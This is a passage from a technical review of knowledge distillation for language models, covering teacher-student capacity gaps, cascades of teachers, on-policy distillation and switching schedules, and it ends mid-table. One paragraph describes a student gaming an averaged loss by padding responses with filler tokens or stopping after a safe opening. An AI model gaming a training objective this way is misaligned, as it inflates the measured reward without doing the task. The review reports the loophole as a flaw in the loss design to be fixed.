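The small student does best with the middle teacher, while the larger one is still improving with the strongest. In this toy version, the best teacher for a student has a loss of $\sqrt{K}$, so a better student needs a better teacher. Similarly, in the full formula, the best teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size.

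The law fitted by Busbridge and colleagues predicted losses to within about 1 per cent. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and the KL divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's capability in every case. They attribute this gap to a difference in learning capacity, which covers both what a model can represent and how well training finds it.

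The law is encouraging for cascades. If the tokens a student trains on under its first teacher count towards $D_S$, then $K$ shrinks as the student trains, and the best second teacher is stronger than the best first one. But Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law to students with one teacher each, so this is an extrapolation.

### Weak and strong teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, varied the teacher's size and its amount of training separately. They trained 24 teachers, with four sizes from 0.7 to 8.0 billion parameters and six training budgets from 10 to 300 billion tokens. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Its loss mixed two parts:

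$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{true next token}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{forward KL to teacher}}$$

They tried six values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1 for each teacher and kept the best. The table shows the change in accuracy over 15 benchmarks, relative to the same student trained without a teacher, which scored about 40 per cent.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
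|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Weak teachers could help. The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens was smaller than the student and had been trained on less text, but it still raised the student's accuracy by 1.3 per cent. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed raised it by 1.5 per cent. These small gains are probably slightly overstated, because each is the best of six runs, selected by the same measure used to report the gain.

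Strong teachers could do worse than middling ones. With 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher beat the 3.8B one, which beat the 8.0B one. The 8.0B teacher's gain was largest after only 30 billion tokens, at +4.3 per cent, and had fallen to +2.8 per cent at 300 billion. These are percentages of a 40 per cent score, so the drop is only about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the 8.0B teacher's results vary by nearly as much between neighbouring rows of the table. The pattern is clearer in the student's loss on text from other sources, which Lu and Liu report as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The 8.0B teacher's improvement in perplexity rose from 1.6 per cent to 8.9 per cent at 100 billion tokens, then fell to 7.2 per cent at 300 billion.

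The student did better with even the strongest teacher in the table than with no teacher. Choosing too strong a teacher only made the gain smaller.

The best teacher depended on the student, as the scaling law predicts. When every model trained on 50 billion tokens, the 0.7B and 1.7B students gained the most accuracy from the 3.8B teacher, while the 3.8B and 8.0B students gained the most from the 8.0B teacher, the largest available. The two studies largely agree that, on text from the training source, the teacher's loss predicts how much the student gains, whatever the teacher's size. But on benchmarks and other kinds of text, Lu and Liu often found that a small teacher with a higher loss improved the student more than a large one with a lower loss, so choosing a teacher by loss alone can miss the better one.

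*Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral on its models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes the same effect in commercial training. In pretraining, Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, was a better teacher than the stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training the stronger teacher did help, so Mistral switched to Medium 3 for supervised fine-tuning. But Mistral had made its students by cutting layers and width out of Small 3.1, so in pretraining the weaker teacher was also the students' parent, which may be why it taught better. (Mistral calls this recipe Cascade Distillation, although the teacher stays the same during pretraining and it is the student that shrinks.)

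### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from how the teacher scores the student's attempts, and never sees the teacher's own solutions. A model can be good at solving problems without being good at scoring those attempts in a way that helps the student learn.

Li and colleagues distilled R1-Distill-7B into JustRL-1.5B, a version of R1-Distill-1.5B with further RL. Although the teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student got worse and ended up roughly where it had been before that RL. It fell to about the same level, along an almost identical path, when the teacher was its own much weaker pre-RL version. Distillation had evidently taught the student to write like the R1-Distill models, and the 7B model's higher score made no difference. A cascade that alternates distillation with RL could lose its RL gains in this way.

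They concluded that, besides a higher score, a teacher needs a way of reasoning compatible with the student's and abilities that the student's own training didn't provide. To test compatibility, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no post-training, with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that scored about the same. One was Qwen3-4B, which had been through the full commercial post-training, and the other was its base version after RL alone. The second teacher shared more of its most likely tokens with the student at the start and taught it better. The overlap under the first teacher eventually caught up, but the student's scores didn't.

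The student seems to learn from the shared tokens. In a successful run, the overlap between the two models' likeliest tokens rose from about 72 to 91 per cent, and the shared tokens carried 97 to 99 per cent of the probability. Training on the shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as the standard method, while training only on tokens that appeared in just one model's list worked much worse. This fits the earlier finding that differences between teacher and student are most useful on tokens to which the student already gives high probability.

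#### The highest-scoring teacher that taught worst

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different measure, informativeness, in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They average the teacher advantage over each response the student writes, then subtract the mean of these averages for wrong responses from the mean for correct ones. If correct responses average −0.20 and wrong ones −0.35, informativeness is +0.15, and the teacher's scores push the student towards correct answers. If it is negative, they push the student towards wrong ones.

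They again used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and compared four teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without further RL. The two teachers without further RL had informativeness near zero, and their students improved quickly at first on easier problems but plateaued early on hard ones. The 4B teacher with RL was the most capable of the four, but its informativeness stayed negative throughout, and its student did worst. The 1.7B teacher with RL started with negative informativeness, which rose above zero during training, and it produced the best student.

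That last case is a problem for using informativeness to choose a teacher. Ranking teachers by their informativeness at the start would have put the eventual winner below both plain models. Informativeness may be better for tracking training than for predicting its result.

The strongest teacher also failed less badly than Wang and colleagues describe. They write that its student stayed near 2 per cent on AIME 2025, but in their final results it scored 13.5 per cent, against 13.7 for the student of the 1.7B teacher. The two students' averages over seven maths benchmarks were also close. The last two columns are for modified losses that shrink extreme teacher advantages.

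| Teacher | Teacher's average | Student, standard loss | Student, clipped advantages | Student, log-compressed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with RL | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with RL | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The student averaged 4.5 before distillation, so both teachers helped it a great deal. But the teacher that was 15 points better produced a slightly worse student, which needs explaining.

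Wang and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the comparison with a better student, Qwen3-1.7B, the post-trained version of the same model, using clipped advantages. This time the student did better with the 4B teacher on three of four maths competitions, averaging 34.4 against 33.4 with the 1.7B teacher. So the same teacher was too far ahead for one student and the better choice for a more advanced one, which is the pattern a cascade depends on. But the gain was small. With the 1.7B teacher, the student had already matched that teacher's own average of 33.4, and with the 4B teacher, which averaged 54.0, it scored only one point higher.

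A measurement by Li and colleagues also conflicts with the informativeness explanation. They measured how often a correct student response gets a higher average teacher advantage than a wrong one. This happened 73 per cent of the time with JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that worked, and 75 per cent of the time with R1-Distill-7B, the teacher that failed. If separating right from wrong answers were all that mattered, the failing teacher should have taught just as well. Li and colleagues suspect that its scores for individual tokens pull the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancel, which would fit the small gradients they saw, but they haven't tested this.

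#### Checking the teacher token by token

One way to look inside these averages is to ask, at each token, whether the teacher's push raises the student's chance of a correct answer. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, do this without any training. They sample 200 responses to a question from the student, then tens of thousands more from selected points inside those responses. This gives an estimate of $s_j$, the chance that the student eventually answers correctly if its next token is $j$. The change to the logits that would raise the student's success rate fastest, and the change that distillation makes, have the same form:

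$$g^{\text{ideal}}_j = p_j\,(s_j - \bar s) \qquad\qquad g^{\text{distil}}_j = p_j\,(a_j - \bar a)$$

Here $p_j$ is the student's probability for the token, $a_j$ is the teacher advantage, and bars denote averages weighted by $p$. The gradient alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

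In the Canberra example, suppose the student answers correctly 90 per cent of the time after "Canberra" and 10 per cent of the time after "Sydney" or "Melbourne". The ideal logit changes are then −0.144 for Sydney, 0.168 for Canberra and −0.024 for Melbourne, while the distillation changes are −0.416, 0.376 and 0.041. The score is 0.98, even though distillation slightly raises Melbourne's logit. If the teacher instead merely prefers "four" to "4", both tokens lead to the same success rate, so distillation changes the logits without making the student more accurate.

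Real scores are far lower. The table gives average scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for two students on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions). The first row shows the scores of a copy of the student that can read a correct solution.

| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
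| Student with solution | .047 ± .021 | .040 ± .028 | .028 ± .024 | .010 ± .024 |
| Qwen3-4B | .018 ± .024 | .000 ± .026 | .040 ± .024 | .017 ± .041 |
| Qwen3-8B | .018 ± .022 | .011 ± .032 | .053 ± .028 | .014 ± .037 |
| Qwen3-14B | .016 ± .021 | .015 ± .032 | .036 ± .035 | .017 ± .035 |

For the 0.6B student, none of the larger teachers scored as well as a copy of the student itself. For the 1.7B student on BoolQ, the larger teachers scored better than the copy, and the 8B teacher scored best. Armandpour and colleagues explain this by comprehensibility, meaning that a very small student can't use reasoning too unlike its own. Scores rise from the 4B teacher to the 8B and fall at the 14B, which matches the usual curve, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could be chance. Nobody trained the students to see whether a higher-scoring teacher produces a better student.

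There is firmer evidence that the teacher's push was more useful on responses that ended in a wrong answer. On BoolQ, the 1.7B student's average score was 0.058 on wrong responses and 0.001 on correct ones. When a student already answers correctly, most of the teacher's disagreement seems to be noise, which may partly explain why strong students are harder to improve.

### How much the gap matters in practice

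In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) accept that the capacity gap exists but doubt that it should often determine the choice of teacher. They study chain-of-thought distillation, in which the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's written reasoning. They mainly challenge *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which reported a clear gap.

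They reran its experiments with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and added a missing comparison, the student's score before distillation. On five maths benchmarks, distillation made most of the students worse, so ranking the teachers there mostly means comparing how much harm each one did.

They also objected to the earlier study's data filter, which kept only the problems that both teachers had solved so that the two students would learn from the same ones. That is a sensible way to isolate the gap, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which a developer would use. Some of the earlier students were also larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

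Their own test used 15 of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, those on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. They let each teacher contribute every example it solved and used only students smaller than their teachers. They compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, and a 32B teacher that writes short reasoning with a 32B teacher that writes long reasoning. They counted a gap effect wherever the less capable teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and that advantage shrank or reversed as students grew.

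Distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks in the first comparison, and gap effects appeared in eight of them. In the second, it helped on 10 tasks, and gap effects appeared in two. The first comparison therefore hardly shows that gap effects are rare. Kajitsuka and colleagues put more weight on the tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, such as sorting words or closing sequences of brackets. On these tasks, the stronger teacher's students were as good or better at every size. The researchers advise checking that distillation helps at all and then, if the candidate teachers differ a lot, taking the stronger one.

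These are mostly single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so a result can easily be off by five points. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that this noise would hide a gap rather than create one. That seems too generous, since luck can also put a weak teacher ahead at small sizes. But when they reran four tasks with three random seeds, no gap effect appeared consistently, which supports their reading.

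The stronger teachers produced better students mainly because they supplied more data. On the two tasks with the biggest differences, they solved 1.3 to 1.8 times as many training examples, and their advantage largely vanished once Kajitsuka and colleagues equalised the data. In on-policy distillation a stronger teacher doesn't supply extra examples, so developers who use that method can't count on the same advantage.

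*Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) fits the same account. It gives small models a memory built from a teacher's successful attempts at tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. An 8B student's accuracy always rose with its teacher's, from 39 per cent with a teacher that scored 34 to 59 per cent with one that scored 91. Teachers that succeeded more often supplied more and better memories. A 4B student did not always do better with a stronger teacher. It reached 49 per cent with GPT-5-mini, which scored 50, but only 38 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 82.

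Sometimes no turning point appears. *ForkLeft* (2026) distils ordinary language models into diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. For both a 4B and an 8B student, each stronger teacher produced a larger gain. The 8B student gained 1.50 points on average from an 8B teacher and 3.22 from a 30B one, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, and the trend hadn't flattened at the strongest teacher. The turning point may have been beyond the range tested, as it was for Lu and Liu's larger students.

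### Adapting the loss or the teacher

A developer with only one strong teacher can still adjust for the gap, most simply by giving the teacher less weight. In Lu and Liu's pretraining runs, the best teacher weight $\alpha$ for benchmark accuracy under the 8.0B teacher rose from 0.4 to 1.0 as the teacher trained on up to 100 billion tokens, then fell to 0.8 at 300 billion. By then the teacher had become too strong for the student, which did better with some of the weight on the true next tokens.

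Another simple change is to the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the student the same maths problems, but in the wording used in JustRL-1.5B's RL training. The overlap started higher, and the student scored higher on all three benchmarks. Using the teacher's own training problems also helped, but it made the student's responses much less varied, so they suggest mixing in other problems.

Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. A distant teacher produces some extreme advantages, a few of which can dominate an update. Clipping restricts every advantage to a fixed range, so with limits of ±2, −3 and −8 both become −2. Log compression replaces an advantage $a$ with $\text{sign}(a)\log(1+|a|)$, which preserves order by turning −3 into −1.39 and −8 into −2.20. Compression worked better with the nearby 1.7B teacher, raising the average from 28.1 to 30.4. With the distant 4B teacher it did almost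 nothing, while clipping raised the average from 26.7 to 28.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme advantages mix real corrections with bias, and that clipping discards more of the bias.

Both changes also address a loophole in the standard loss, which averages the advantage over a response. Suppose a wrong response has 1,000 tokens with an average advantage of −0.5. If the student adds 4,000 filler tokens with an advantage of zero, the average rises to −0.1, which cuts the penalty by 80% without improving the reasoning. In one run with the 4B teacher, the student's responses grew until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed, while the average advantage kept rising. Responses also became too short in some cases, because a student can get a good average by writing a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stopping. Some failures that seem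 to come from too strong a teacher may therefore come from a badly designed average.

*Knowledge Distillation from a Stronger Teacher* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2022) describes an older, related method that trains the student to match the teacher's ranking of the options rather than its exact probabilities.

The remaining option is to change the teacher. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train the teacher to move towards the student, then distil as usual. Done naively, this can make the student worse. When they trained a 3B teacher to match a 0.5B student's probabilities on a task about dates, the distilled student's accuracy rose from 30.2 to 38.5 per cent after 40 steps of adapting the teacher. By step 80, the teacher had picked up the student's mistakes. Its own accuracy had fallen from 59.2 to 43.8 per cent, and its student's had dropped to 29.0.

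To solve this, they adapt the teacher with RL, rewarding it for correct answers, for staying close to the student at the tokens where the two differ most, and for leaving out long, routine steps. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, the 0.5B student scored 33.1 per cent before distillation, 39.2 after ordinary distillation and 45.5 after distillation from the adapted teacher. On two of those benchmarks they also tried a 1.5B model as an intermediate teacher. The student scored 38.1 per cent with that teacher and 42.7 with the adapted one.

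Part of the gain may come from the teacher getting better rather than closer to the student, since the reward for correct answers raised the teacher's own average from 67.9 to 69.4 per cent. The benefit was much smaller on competition maths, 25.5 per cent against 24.8, and the naive method did better in one set-up. The adaptation also fits the teacher to the student as it was at the start. In a cascade the student would have changed by each switch, so the developer would probably have to adapt every new teacher.

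## How teachers are ordered and switched

The best teacher for a student depends on how good the student already is, so planning a cascade means deciding which teachers to use, in what order, when to switch from one to the next, and how to make the switch less abrupt. Researchers have studied all of these decisions, but usually one at a time and rarely with more than two teachers in sequence.

### Building a series of teachers

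The easiest series of teachers to obtain is a family of published models in several sizes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a cautious use of such a family in pretraining, where each student learned from a model one size up. The 550-billion-parameter Ultra taught the 120-billion Super, and the previous generation's Super taught the 30-billion Lightning. Without a run in which Ultra teaches Lightning directly, it is hard to know how much Lightning benefited from having the smaller teacher.

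A developer who has a strong teacher but no intermediate models has to make them. One way is to use the teacher assistants of Mirzadeh and colleagues, which Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj (2026) tested in *Beyond One-Step Distillation* on two older families of language models, GPT-2 and OPT. They distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million, either directly or through assistants with 760 and 340 million. For OPT, they distilled a 13-billion-parameter model into a 1.3-billion one, with assistants of 6.7 and 2.7 billion. They scored the students on 500 held-out instructions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence the student reproduces, and with perplexity, where lower is better.

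| Path to the smallest student | GPT-2 ROUGE-L | GPT-2 perplexity | OPT ROUGE-L | OPT perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24.60 | 23.93 | 26.70 | 13.79 |
| Through the larger assistant | 27.20 | 21.56 | 30.57 | 12.52 |
| Through the smaller assistant | 27.00 | 21.76 | 30.13 | 12.99 |
| Through both | 24.10 | 22.31 | 30.46 | 11.88 |
| (Original teacher) | 27.60 | 21.94 | 29.20 | 17.83 |

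Using one assistant helped every time, while adding a second was less reliable. According to the abstract, multi-step distillation always improves both measures, but the GPT-2 student that went through both assistants had a lower ROUGE-L score than the one that learned directly from the teacher. For OPT, using both assistants gave the best perplexity and a ROUGE-L score just below the best achieved with a single assistant.

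Yim and colleagues suggest that a wider size gap between teacher and student calls for more steps. Their numbers don't fit this very well, because the GPT-2 teacher is 12.5 times as large as its student and the OPT teacher only 10 times. They also expected the best assistant to be near the geometric midpoint of the two sizes, which is about 420 million parameters for GPT-2 and 4.1 billion for OPT. In both families, the larger assistant did slightly better, although the smaller one is closer to the midpoint. Their final explanation is that the assistant's quality matters most, which makes sense for a chain, because the last student misses whatever an assistant failed to learn.

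A cascade could use the same assistants without that loss. The 120-million student would learn from the 340-million assistant, then the 760-million one, and finally the original teacher. This would require one extra distillation run for each assistant.

A developer who trained the final teacher and kept its earlier checkpoints can use them as the earlier teachers without training any other models. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied why these checkpoints help, using a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of the bits in a small hidden subset are 1. This is hard to learn from labels, because knowing only some of the hidden bits doesn't help predict the answer. The paper found that a student learned faster from successive checkpoints than from the finished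 teacher, and proved that it needs fewer examples. The checkpoints provide a sequence of easier lessons that the finished teacher no longer does. The paper observed something similar in language models, where the teacher gradually learned features that depend on longer stretches of text.

*Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) chooses a checkpoint for each stage by its performance on the task and by how easily the current student can approximate it. The paper reports that ease matters most early in training, when the student is weak, and that performance counts for more as the student improves. On one of its specialised benchmarks, the student scored 0.711, against 0.667 for the finished teacher. But checkpoints of one model are all the same size, so they can narrow a gap in skill but can't make up for a student that is too small.

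### Which problems each teacher gets

The most direct test of teacher order comes from Cao and colleagues, whose curriculum-guided progressive distillation (May 2026) orders the training problems as well as the teachers. It works like this:

1. Rank the training problems from easy to hard. If worked solutions exist, count the reasoning steps and break ties by length. Otherwise use the student's own loss on each problem.
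2. Test the candidate teachers on a small validation set and drop any below a threshold, which was 80 per cent accuracy for GSM8K and 60 per cent for MATH, a harder set of competition problems.
3. Order the remaining $m$ teachers from weakest to strongest.
4. Cut the ranked problems into $m$ consecutive segments, from easiest to hardest.
5. Train the student on the first segment with the weakest teacher, then continue from the same parameters on the next segment with the next teacher, until the segments run out.

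Each teacher wrote its solutions in advance, and the students trained on them by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. All methods used the same solutions and training budget. The main experiments each used two Qwen2.5 teachers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters for GSM8K and 7 and 14 billion for MATH. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for the Qwen students. In the "matched" rows, problems are ranked by the student's loss.

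| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B student | MATH, 3B student | StrategyQA, 0.5B student | ARC-Challenge, 0.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.414 | 0.475 | 0.253 | 0.171 |
| Better single teacher | 0.449 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.455 |
| Best single teacher with problems ordered easy to hard | 0.457 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.469 |
| Weaker then stronger teacher, problems shuffled | 0.460 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.463 |
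| Weaker then stronger teacher, matched to difficulty | 0.482 | 0.566 | 0.555 | 0.488 |
| Easy to hard, but stronger teacher first | 0.451 | 0.552 | 0.525 | 0.463 |
| (Stronger teacher's own accuracy) | 0.949 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.943 |

Putting two teachers in sequence did very little on its own. It raised the GSM8K score by about one point, roughly the variation between repeated runs, and added nothing on MATH. Matching the harder problems to the stronger teacher produced most of the gain, and ranking by reasoning steps took the GSM8K score slightly higher, to 0.485. Even then, the student had closed only about 13 per cent of its gap to the stronger teacher. (The large jumps on StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge, which test common-sense and science questions, come mostly from students learning to put their answers in the required format.)

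The reversed run supports the claim that matching teachers to problem difficulty matters, but it can't show that the order in time matters. It puts the stronger teacher first while the problems still run from easy to hard, so the weaker teacher gets the hard problems, where it makes many more mistakes. Cao and colleagues also tried putting the hard problems and the weaker teacher first, which scored 0.455 on GSM8K, but this too gives the weaker teacher the hard problems. The missing experiment would start with the stronger teacher on the hard problems and finish with the weaker teacher on the easy ones. If that did just as well, the benefit would come from which teacher teaches which problems, and there would be no reason to expect it from a cascade.

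The switch also came halfway through the data, whether or not the student had stopped improving, so the experiments provide little evidence about a student that has reached a plateau. Moving the switch earlier or later changed the results only mildly, and the best split was often near the middle. Cao and colleagues tried a third teacher in a supplementary test, and the changes ranged from −0.003 to +0.010 across two students and four benchmarks. Using the partly trained student to re-rank the remaining problems at the halfway point also gave no consistent gain.

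Adding the teacher schedule to on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own text, lowered the score in a preliminary GSM8K experiment, which is more worrying for a cascade. Cao and colleagues explain that on-policy training already keeps the text close to what the student can handle, so a gentler first teacher helps less. Changing teachers also changes the score that every token receives, which can undo some of what the student has just learned. They suggest using one strong teacher throughout. This is only one benchmark, and in earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, a more advanced student did gain slightly more from the stronger teacher. But each of those students learned from a single teacher, so the GSM8K experiment is the only direct test of an on-policy switch in this line of work.

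### When to switch

Cao and colleagues list adapting the switch between teachers during training as an open problem. The student's loss and score are the natural signals to watch.

Zheng and colleagues drop the teacher when the loss plateaus and continue with RL alone, but the same rule could just as well be used to switch to a new teacher. The student's lead over RL alone stopped growing at about the time the loss went flat, so in that run the plateau did mark the point at which the teacher stopped being useful.

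*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) combines RL with on-policy distillation to train agents on tasks that give a grade only at the end. It sets the weight on distillation by the gap between the student's recent average score and the teacher's. The weight starts high, shrinks as the gap closes and drops to zero near parity. The average lags one step behind so that an update can't affect its own weight. The paper uses this schedule because adding distillation to RL helped less as the student approached its teacher, and did harm near parity.

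A rule that switches teachers only when the student matches its teacher's score would never switch if the student stalled halfway. A flat loss also doesn't show why progress stopped. A sensible rule would switch when the student matches its teacher's score or its loss flattens, then use the remaining score gap to choose between a stronger teacher and one closer to the student. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

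The best time to switch may also depend on how the developer measures success. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) splits training into an exploration phase and a refinement phase, and compares switching at fixed points with switching at a plateau. The switch is between phases rather than teachers, but the question of timing is the same. In 300-step runs, the plateau rule gave a higher chance that at least one of several attempts solves a problem (p@n), while switching two thirds of the way through gave better average accuracy per attempt, which is an estimate of p@1. Including the exploration phase also helped p@n more than average accuracy. On MathVerse, a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, it raised p@16 by 9 to 11 points and average accuracy by about one point or less. A developer who plans to follow distillation with RL might care more about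 p@n, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

Timing is riskier when the next teacher is a copy of the student, because a badly timed copy preserves the student's mistakes. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compares ways of refreshing such a teacher. Copying the student every one or two steps is too frequent, since the teacher picks up each temporary fluctuation and can no longer correct it. A running average of the student's parameters has the same problem, because it never stops moving. Refreshing at longer fixed intervals keeps the teacher stable, but a refresh may come when the student is doing badly and copy the damage into the teacher in a single step. The paper proposes refreshing only when the teacher has stayed frozen long enough, the student's reward looks healthy, and the student's longest responses are not getting too long.

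The same idea applies to a cascade of outside teachers. If the student's responses are getting longer and its score is falling when the plateau rule triggers, it would be better to go back to an earlier checkpoint before switching to the next teacher.

#### Different skills peak at different times

One switch for the whole student may be too crude. In developing Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA distilled several specialist teachers into one student, each scoring the responses in its own domain. Some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others were still improving. NVIDIA therefore ran two stages:

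| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 steps | 40 steps |
| Agentic tasks | Specialist, 35% of prompts | Specialist retired |
| Reasoning | Specialist, 25% | Specialist retired |
| Chat and human preferences | Specialist, 20% | Same specialist, 30% |
| Using tools on images | Specialist, 15% | Same specialist, 20% |
| Other visual reasoning | None | New specialist, 20% |
| Video | None | New specialist, 20% |
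| Self-anchor | 5% | 10% |

The self-anchor is a frozen copy of the student from the start of the stage. While the student still matches it, every teacher advantage is zero and the anchor has no effect. If the student drifts on the anchor's prompts, the anchor pulls it back. In stage 2, the anchor took over the prompts of the retired agentic and reasoning specialists, so the student kept practising those skills without learning more from teachers that had begun to do harm.

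These teachers differ by subject and aren't ordered from weak to strong, so this isn't a cascade in the full sense. But a developer could use the same procedure in a cascade, freezing the student at each switch and using the frozen copy to protect the skills that the new teacher doesn't improve.

### Preparing the student for a new teacher

A much better teacher may still be bad at scoring the student's responses, because it learned to write differently. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this problem in a 550-billion-parameter student. Its developers had trained more than ten specialist teachers in parallel, many on their own sets of example responses, and simply distilling from all of them worked poorly. Before on-policy distillation, they added a warm-up, a very light round of supervised fine-tuning on data from the teacher's own training, to make the student's responses more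 like text the teacher could judge.

The warm-up made a large difference on GDPVal, which tests professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports, and on BrowseComp, which requires searching the web. It made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

| Benchmark | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled after warm-up | Teacher | Recovery rate without | Recovery rate with |
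|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 31% | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 10% | 67% |
| HLE (no tools) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 11% | 17% |

NVIDIA attributes the difference to the source of each teacher's advantage. The agentic teachers mostly made better choices among actions the student could already take, such as when to call a tool. Once the student worked in a similar way, these teachers' scores became useful. The reasoning teacher had been fine-tuned further on 40 billion tokens, largely solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and then trained with more RL. The student rarely wrote reasoning of that kind, and a light warm-up didn't change that.

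This agrees with the finding of Zhao and colleagues that fine-tuning before distillation did not end the stall in maths. But the gains on GDPVal and BrowseComp could also have come from the warm-up teaching the student directly. For office tasks, the student was fine-tuned on a strong model's complete attempts at similar assignments, which is itself a form of off-policy distillation. The comparison doesn't include a score for the student after the warm-up but before distillation, which would show how much each contributed.

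NVIDIA suggests avoiding the mismatch by giving the teachers and the student the same supervised fine-tuning before the teachers specialise. The Nemotron 3.5 Super teachers fit that pattern, since they all started from the student's RL checkpoint. A developer who brings in a larger teacher from elsewhere can't do this, so the warm-up is probably most useful for the kind of switch that a cascade needs.

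Another precaution is to start with a low learning rate. When the 30-billion-parameter Lightning began learning from the 120-billion Super, NVIDIA set the rate at $10^{-5}$, the lowest value from Lightning's original pretraining. It raised the rate to $10^{-4}$ over 200 billion tokens and lowered it again over the remaining 800 billion. The low initial rate was meant to keep the student from drifting too far from what it already knew. NVIDIA also kept a weight of 0.1 on the true next token in the loss, because a teacher's probabilities alone give little signal about rare tokens.

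### Smoothing the target

Even after a warm-up, a new teacher will consider some of the student's tokens almost impossible. Each such token produces an extreme negative advantage, which clipping simply cuts off. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, replace the teacher with a mixture of the teacher and the current student, which they call a proximal teacher. If $w$ is the teacher's share of the mixture, the new target and the new advantage are

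$$\tilde q = w\,q + (1-w)\,p, \qquad \log\frac{\tilde q}{p} = \log\Big(w\,\frac{q}{p} + 1 - w\Big)$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities as before. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 and the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The plain advantage is log(0.001/0.5) ≈ −6.2. The smoothed target is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.40, so the advantage becomes log(0.40/0.5) ≈ −0.22. No token can score lower than log 0.8 ≈ −0.223, however much the teacher dislikes it.

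| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Plain advantage | Smoothed target | Smoothed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.21 | 0.400 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.450 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.380 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.101 | 4.61 |

The formula shrinks the largest penalty by a factor of nearly 30, but it keeps most of the reward for a token to which the teacher gives high probability and the student almost none. Such rewards do little harm because the student seldom draws those tokens. Xie and colleagues prove that the average squared advantage can't exceed a limit, about 0.18 when $w$ is 0.2, no matter how far apart the two models are. Mixing the log-probabilities instead would not have helped, since it only multiplies every advantage by $w$.

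The target is a mixture of the student and the real teacher, so it moves as the student improves. If the student matched the mixture exactly, its distance from the teacher would shrink by a fifth each round, leaving about 11 per cent after ten rounds and 1 per cent after twenty. But each round leaves some error, and Xie and colleagues argue that the student ends up no closer to the teacher than it would have without smoothing, unless it also gets better at matching each intermediate target. Smoothing should therefore make training more stable, but it should not give a small student more capacity.

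The gains in the experiments were large. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The 30B teacher uses about 3 billion of its parameters per token.

| Student | Teacher | Before | Plain on-policy distillation | Their full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
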